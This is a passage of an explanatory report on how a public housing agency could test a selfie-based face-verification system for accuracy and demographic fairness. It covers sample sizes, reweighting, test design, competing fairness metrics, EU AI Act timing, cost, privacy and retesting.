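The last requirement is accessibility. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, points out that a highly accurate system can still shut out people who cannot give it a usable picture or cannot recover from a failure on their own. A blind applicant, for example, may be unable to line up the card with the frame on the screen.

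The target population is everyone entitled to housing support, including people who now apply on paper. The agency can describe this population without collecting face images. It can get people's ages and regions from its records, and its website logs show which phones people use and how fast their connections are. A short survey at its offices can cover those who never visit the website.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), a standard for tests that compare groups, requires the tester to write a plan before testing begins. The plan must name the groups, the error rates to measure and the size of difference that matters. It must also explain how the tester will collect demographic details, which conditions will vary, and why the sample is large enough. The plan must state the accepted risks of reporting a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does.

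The standard does not set a maximum acceptable difference. Regulators and buyers decide that, so the five-point limit is the agency's own choice. The agency should fix the limit before it sees any results, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick one that the preferred supplier meets.

Testers should also ask people which group they belong to instead of guessing from the picture. In an example from ISO/IEC, a lens that distorts the face could change both the similarity score and the guessed group, creating a false link between them. Many fairness tests rely on automatic guesses. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) argues that more reliable guesses make the measured differences less biased and less variable. Random mistakes in assigning people to groups usually make the measured difference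 smaller than the real one. If two equally large groups have failure rates of 5% and 15%, and 10% of the people in each are assigned to the other group, the measured rates are 6% and 14%.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 treats variables such as age, height, skin lightness and ethnicity in detail. It mentions disabilities, strokes and cleft lips as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly, so the agency has to add such groups itself. The details may also change, since a revision began in January 2025, three months after the standard was published, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

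### How many people to test

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Showing that fewer than one impostor in 10,000 passes would take 30,000 independent impostor attempts without a false match.

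This "rule of 3" comes from general statistics. NIST (2015) lists a 1983 medical article on it and an early guide for biometric testers, Mansfield and Wayman's *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (2002).

When errors do occur, a companion rule is that with 30 independent errors, the true rate lies within about 30% of the measured one, with 90% confidence. The random error in a count of 30 is about √30, or 18% of the count, and 90% confidence requires a margin of 1.645 times that, or 30%. At a failure rate of 10%, the agency gets 30 failures from 300 people, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%.

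Comparing two groups takes more people. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

| Failure rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
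|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 690 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,840 |

The agency wants to compare three age bands (under 40, 40 to 64, and 65 or over), three skin-tone bands, and women with men. Each of these eight groups needs 690 people, but every volunteer counts toward one age band, one skin-tone band and one sex. If the agency recruits evenly by age band, skin-tone band and sex, 2,070 volunteers are enough.

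These groups give seven pairwise comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 30%. Dividing the 5% risk among the seven comparisons keeps the overall risk within 5% but raises the requirement to about 1,090 people per group, or 3,270 in all. The American study of identity checks used a bootstrap margin instead to deal with the same problem. The agency could also keep to 2,070 volunteers and treat a single surprising difference as a reason for a second test.

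The agency will never find 690 volunteers with facial paralysis, but testing 60 would still be useful. If the system fails for none of them, the failure rate for this group is probably below 5%. If it fails for 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 32%, so the system misses the 10% target and the agency must offer these users an alternative.

### Repeated use of the same people

The rules of 3 and 30 assume independent trials. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), an older edition of the general testing standard, presents them under a heading that states this assumption. Testers easily forget it, because asking 690 people for three selfies each costs much less than recruiting 2,070 people.

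How much the extra selfies add depends on how similar one person's results are. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same person is *r*, the number of attempts has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1)r.

With three attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so 2,070 selfies give about as much information as 1,035 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the second and third selfies add no information. This problem doesn't affect the agency's main claim because it uses one result per applicant, pass or fail after up to three attempts.

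The false match rate (FMR) is harder to measure, since every comparison involves two people. Pairing each of the 2,070 selfies with everyone else's identity card gives about 4.3 million impostor comparisons, but only about one in 18, or 238,000, pairs people of the same sex, age band and skin tone. At an FMR of one in 10,000, those 238,000 comparisons would produce 24 false matches, and a few volunteers with common faces might account for most of them. Twenty-four false matches are enough to show that a threshold is badly wrong, but too few to distinguish an FMR of one in 10,000 from one in 8,000.

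The ordinary bootstrap works for the share of applicants who fail, because each person contributes one result. FMRs are averages (U-statistics) over pairs of people, and the same person appears in many pairs. Conti and Clémençon's *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* shows that the ordinary bootstrap is not valid for these rates and that the resampled values need recentring first. A buyer can reasonably ask which method produced the interval in a supplier's report.

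### Reweighting a test to match the users

One supplier has already tested 1,000 people from an online panel. They were younger than the agency's applicants.

| Age | Share of the panel | Share of applicants | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 40% | 2% |
| 40 to 64 | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| 65 or over | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The supplier advertises a failure rate of 3.2%, which is correct for its panel because it weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of the panel (0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 10%). The agency should instead weight the same rates by each group's share of its applicants, which gives 5.0% (0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%).

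The new figure is also less certain, because only 100 people in the panel were 65 or over and their ten failures now account for three of the five percentage points. The standard error rises from about 0.55 to 1.0 points. If the supplier had recruited 1,000 people in three equal groups, the standard error would have been about 0.66 points.

Reweighting by age assumes that older people in the panel are like older applicants in everything else that affects the check, which may not be true. Suppose the check fails 5% of older people with a recent phone and 30% of those with an old one. In the online panel, 20% of older members had an old phone, so their overall failure rate is the 10% shown in the table. Among older applicants for housing support, 60% have an old phone, so their failure rate is 20%, and the rate for all applicants is 8.0%.

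The supplier could reweight by age and phone together, but then its estimate for older people with old phones would come from only 20 people, six of whom failed. The 95% interval for their failure rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Reweighting by lighting has the same problem, and the supplier probably never recorded the lighting. Reweighting also couldn't correct for old phones if nobody in the panel had one.

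Some causes of a mismatch are also hard to measure. For example, people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with apps than people who don't. Researchers at Télécom Paris note that correct weights depend on knowing how people entered the sample, and that this process is often too complicated to write down. Reweighting is an easy way to find out that a published rate is too optimistic, but the agency shouldn't use it to justify signing a contract.

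### Too many combinations

The agency's three age bands, three skin-tone bands and two sexes make 18 groups of people. Three classes of phone, three kinds of light and three connection speeds make 27 combinations of conditions. A fully crossed design, which tests every group under every combination of conditions, has 486 cells. Filling each cell with 690 people would take about 335,000 volunteers, more than the number of applications in a year.

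The agency can find out how many applicants will fail without controlling the test conditions. All 2,070 volunteers can try the check at home, on their own phones, whenever they like, and the mix of conditions will roughly match real use if the volunteers are representative of applicants. Finding out why applicants fail requires a smaller test in which the agency sets the light and the connection. ISO/IEC describes this as a trade-off between external validity, which is high in realistic tests, and internal validity, which is high in controlled ones. Testers must report where their conditions differ from real use.

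In the controlled test, each volunteer can try several conditions. Suppose 600 people use the check in both even and dim light, and 45 fail in both, 45 only in dim light and 15 only in even light. The failure rates are 15% in dim light and 10% in even light, and the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points. If the agency tested different people in each light, it would need about 2,700 volunteers in total for the same precision. The order of the conditions should be random, since people improve with practice.

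Testing fewer combinations saves more. The following design uses nine of the 27 conditions. Each cell shows the connection speed.

| | Dim room | Window behind the face | Even light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | Slow | Medium | Fast |
| Mid-range phone | Medium | Fast | Slow |
| New phone | Fast | Slow | Medium |

The design pairs each class of phone once with each kind of light and once with each speed, and it pairs each kind of light once with each speed. If 200 people with each class of phone try the three conditions in their row, there will be 600 attempts for each kind of light and each speed. The agency can then estimate the average effect of each of the three factors.

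Testing fewer conditions means that the design cannot separate an average effect from the effect of a particular combination. Suppose the check fails only when an old phone is used in a dim room, and the design tests that combination only on a slow connection. The agency may then blame the network. A tenth condition, with an old phone and a dim room but a fast connection, would show whether the network was the cause. Since conditions that seem harmless alone can cause serious problems together, the agency should add the two or three combinations it most fears, even if the partial design leaves them out.

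The evaluation must also avoid testing each group of users under only one set of conditions. If all the older volunteers bring old phones, evaluators cannot separate the effects of age and equipment. They can do so by lending new phones to some older volunteers and old phones to some younger ones.

### Fairness measures that disagree

With failure rates for eight groups, the agency may want a single number for how unequal a system is. Several exist, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In this invented case, two systems each face three groups:

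| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in the three groups | 1%, 1%, 4% | 8%, 10%, 13% |
| Highest minus lowest | 3 points | 5 points |
| Highest divided by lowest | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Highest divided by the geometric mean | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is zero when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. For *n* groups with failure rates *xᵢ* and an average rate of x̄, it is

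G = [n / (n − 1)] × ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

For system A, the differences between the groups are 0, 3 and 3. The double sum counts each twice, for a total of 12. With an average of 2, the formula gives 1.5 × 12/36, or 0.50.

System A is fairer by the first measure and system B by the other three. But system A turns away a smaller share of its worst-served group than system B does of its best-served group. An agency that chose system B for its lower Gini coefficient would therefore turn away more people in every group, including the one it meant to protect.

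ISO/IEC 19795-10 lets evaluators compare two groups by the difference or the ratio between their rates. For three or more groups, it offers the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of the rates, and the Gini coefficient. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the standard calls for results by group but does not prescribe one overall score. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that it also recommends applying the same threshold to all groups.

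Scores that combine false matches with false rejections raise a further difficulty. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tried three of them on 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study:

- The Fairness Discrepancy Rate takes the largest difference between groups in each error rate, averages the two with chosen weights and subtracts the result from 1. More than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1. Differences in false matches hardly counted, because the rates are so small. A gap between 0.001% and 0.1%, a factor of 100, changes the score less than a gap between rejection rates of 2.0% and 2.1%. False matches made up half of the typical result only at a weight of 99%.
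- The Inequity Rate multiplies ratios instead. It gives false matches more influence, but has no upper limit and cannot be calculated if any group has no errors.
- The third score averages the Gini coefficients of the two error rates. Howard and colleagues proposed it themselves to avoid both faults.

Testers can manipulate the Gini coefficient by choosing how to group people. For example, error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10 and reduces the coefficient to zero.

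Two of the paper's contributors, John Howard and Yevgeniy Sirotin, later edited 19795-10, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*. The paper suggests narrowing the choice of algorithms by discarding any that is both less accurate and less fair than another, which left nine of the 126 algorithms. This is a sensible first filter, but it would keep system B in the invented case because B has the lower Gini coefficient.

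In 2026 Fime, a company that tests payment and identity products, worked with academic partners to compare 19 fairness measures. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems*, the measures can lead to different conclusions about the same system, and the right choice depends on the kind of bias at issue. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported the finding as showing that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

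*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a separate experiment, is weaker evidence. It divided the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild by the first letter of their names and reported strong disagreement between measures. But in its published example, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so the same groups fare worst on all three measures. The disagreement index may be high partly because it counts falling accuracy and rising error rates as disagreement, although both mean worse performance.

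*Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes combining many group results into one number as a modelling choice that people often overlook. The housing agency's safest choice is probably to publish every group's rate and compare failure rates by their differences in percentage points, since these correspond to people turned away. Ratios suit false matches better because the rates are tiny. The agency should name both measures in its plan, along with the limit on each group's failure rate that would have ruled out system B.

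### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk AI systems trained on data, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will be used. A supplier could hardly meet this requirement for street cameras in Lisbon using only American police portraits. But the Act doesn't set sample sizes or a limit on differences between groups, so a tester still needs the arithmetic above.

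These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

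The housing agency's selfie check would probably still fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. If the software also used AI to judge whether applicants qualify for support, another entry on the Act's high-risk list would cover it. The agency can still copy the wording of Article 10 into its contract, and data protection law already applies to every selfie it collects.

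### Four tests in order

A sequence of tests can settle all four of the agency's claims if each test is used only for conclusions that its faces and conditions support. No single test would be enough.

| Stage | What it may decide | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | Whether the software works, and which conditions need a test with people | The supplier, the final threshold or any failure rate |
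| Archive of real photographs | Which matchers to reject, and a first threshold | How many applicants will fail |
| Volunteers | Which finalist to buy, and whether it meets the limits for each group | How people who never volunteer will fare |
| Limited launch | Whether to expand, pause or change the settings | The exact cause of a difference |

The agency starts with synthetic faces because they cost little and put nobody's privacy at risk if the generator has not copied real people. It can send thousands of invented selfies and specimen cards through each product at different sizes, angles and levels of brightness to find crashes and timeouts, which are faults regardless of whose face is in the picture. *Specificity crucial for useful biometrics tests, training with synthetic data* (Biometric Update, 2023) reports that NIST's Patrick Grother saw value in synthetic data for developers' own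 speed tests during a 2023 panel discussion. If a product fails much more often on dim pictures, the agency adds dim rooms to the conditions it tests with volunteers.

The archive stage reduces perhaps ten suppliers to three. The agency can use NIST's results to remove weak matchers, but shouldn't use them to choose between strong ones. At the same panel, William Graves of the Department of Homeland Security said that the US Defense Department uses an algorithm that has not been among the leaders in NIST's tests, because it works very well on the department's own pictures. Homeland Security, which supplies some of NIST's test pictures, finds that NIST's results agree more closely with its own. The agency should therefore look for an archive of selfies and identity cards, or pay for access to one. It can use the archive to set a first threshold, with impostors of the same sex and similar age,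 and then check that threshold on the volunteers, because a threshold can fail on new faces.

The 2,070 volunteers then use all three remaining products at home, in random order. The agency can begin with 100 volunteers. If 30 of them fail with one product, its true failure rate is almost certainly above 20%, and the agency can drop it at once. The agency then runs the controlled test with 600 people on the likely winner, while it can still change the on-screen instructions or the liveness check.

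In the last stage, the agency offers the winning system to 5,000 real applicants. Everyone who fails the check gets an appointment, so nobody loses support because of a failure. At the appointments, staff can use other documents to see how many of the rejected people were genuine, which solves much of the problem of unknown identities. The identities of those who don't come remain uncertain, so the agency should report a range for the number of genuine people rejected. The launch cannot test whether the system meets the limit on false matches, because nobody knows how many impostors tried. If the failure rate is 14% among applicants but was 9% among the volunteers, the agency should trust the 14% and look for the reason for the difference. Making the purchase depend on a test in the buyer's own setting, as the Stanford protocol advises, lets the agency end the contract if the system fails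 that test.

### Cost and privacy

A volunteer test can save a large agency more than it costs, but a small one may not be able to afford it. Using invented sums, 2,070 volunteers at €50 each cost about €104,000, and staff and analysis might double that. Every percentage point of failures sends 2,000 more people a year to an office. If an appointment costs €30, a product with a failure rate two points lower saves €120,000 a year, so the test would pay for itself in under two years. For an agency with 5,000 applicants, the test would cost more than it saved. Such an agency could share a test with others that serve similar people, or go directly from the archive to a careful, limited launch.

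Testers can also get more comparisons from each volunteer. iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 9* describes guidance for affordable tests of complete systems on mobile phones. Volunteers use the phone normally, and the tester evaluates false acceptances later, offline, so nobody has to be paid to pose as an impostor thousands of times. The guidance concerns checks that run on the phone itself, but the housing agency can save money in the same way by comparing stored selfies with other people's cards.

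Privacy is the harder objection, because the test creates a new collection of faces, identity cards and ethnic details, possibly from people who depend on the agency for their rent. Pedro Torres, who runs the face-recognition company Youverse, told the 2023 panel that pictures collected with consent are scarce and therefore expensive. His company fills some gaps with synthetic faces but does not consider them a replacement for real ones.

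The agency can reduce the risk without giving up the test. It can recruit volunteers from outside its current caseload, so that nobody feels obliged to agree. It can store demographic answers separately from pictures, let an outside laboratory hold both, and delete the pictures on a fixed date. For the launch, it needs only the result of each step, the phone model and the outcome of the appointment. The EU's AI Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not work.

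People who refuse to take part in a test may differ from those who agree, and once the volunteers' pictures are deleted, they can't be used to test the next version of the software. Storing the pictures for a fixed period, say two years with the volunteers' consent, is a compromise between protecting privacy and allowing later tests. But if a supplier skips the test for the sake of privacy, the applicants become its test subjects without being told.

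### Reporting and retesting

The reporting requirements in 19795-10 cover the design, the intended use, the people tested, the policy on thresholds and the treatment of exceptions. The housing agency, for example, could usefully report that 90 of 690 volunteers aged 65 or over failed after three attempts (13.0%, 95% interval 10.7% to 15.8%). Of these, 41 failed at the card step, 30 at the liveness check and 19 at the face match. The report would also give the software version, threshold, range of phones and dates.

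The report should give counts, including the number of people who gave up partway, because readers can combine and reweight them. They can't do that with a statement that the system "showed no significant bias".

A change to any part of the system can make these figures obsolete, but the agency does not always have to repeat the whole evaluation. If the supplier updates only the matcher, the agency can run the old and new versions on the volunteers' stored pictures and compare the results pair by pair. If the supplier changes the camera screen, the quality check or the liveness check, the agency cannot reuse the stored pictures, because people would now take different ones. It then needs new volunteers, perhaps a few hundred at first. It also needs new volunteers if the threshold rises substantially, if the country issues a new identity card, or if a change in the law brings in applicants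 of another age or from another country.

Between tests, the agency can track the share of applicants who fail each month. That share includes impostors, so it isn't a false rejection rate, but a sudden change signals a fault. With about 16,700 applications a month and a failure rate of 10%, the random error is 0.23 points, so a rise to 11% would be easy to notice. For a phone model with 400 users a month, the random error is 1.5 points. The agency would probably notice a rise to 15% within a month, but might need several months to notice a rise to 12%.
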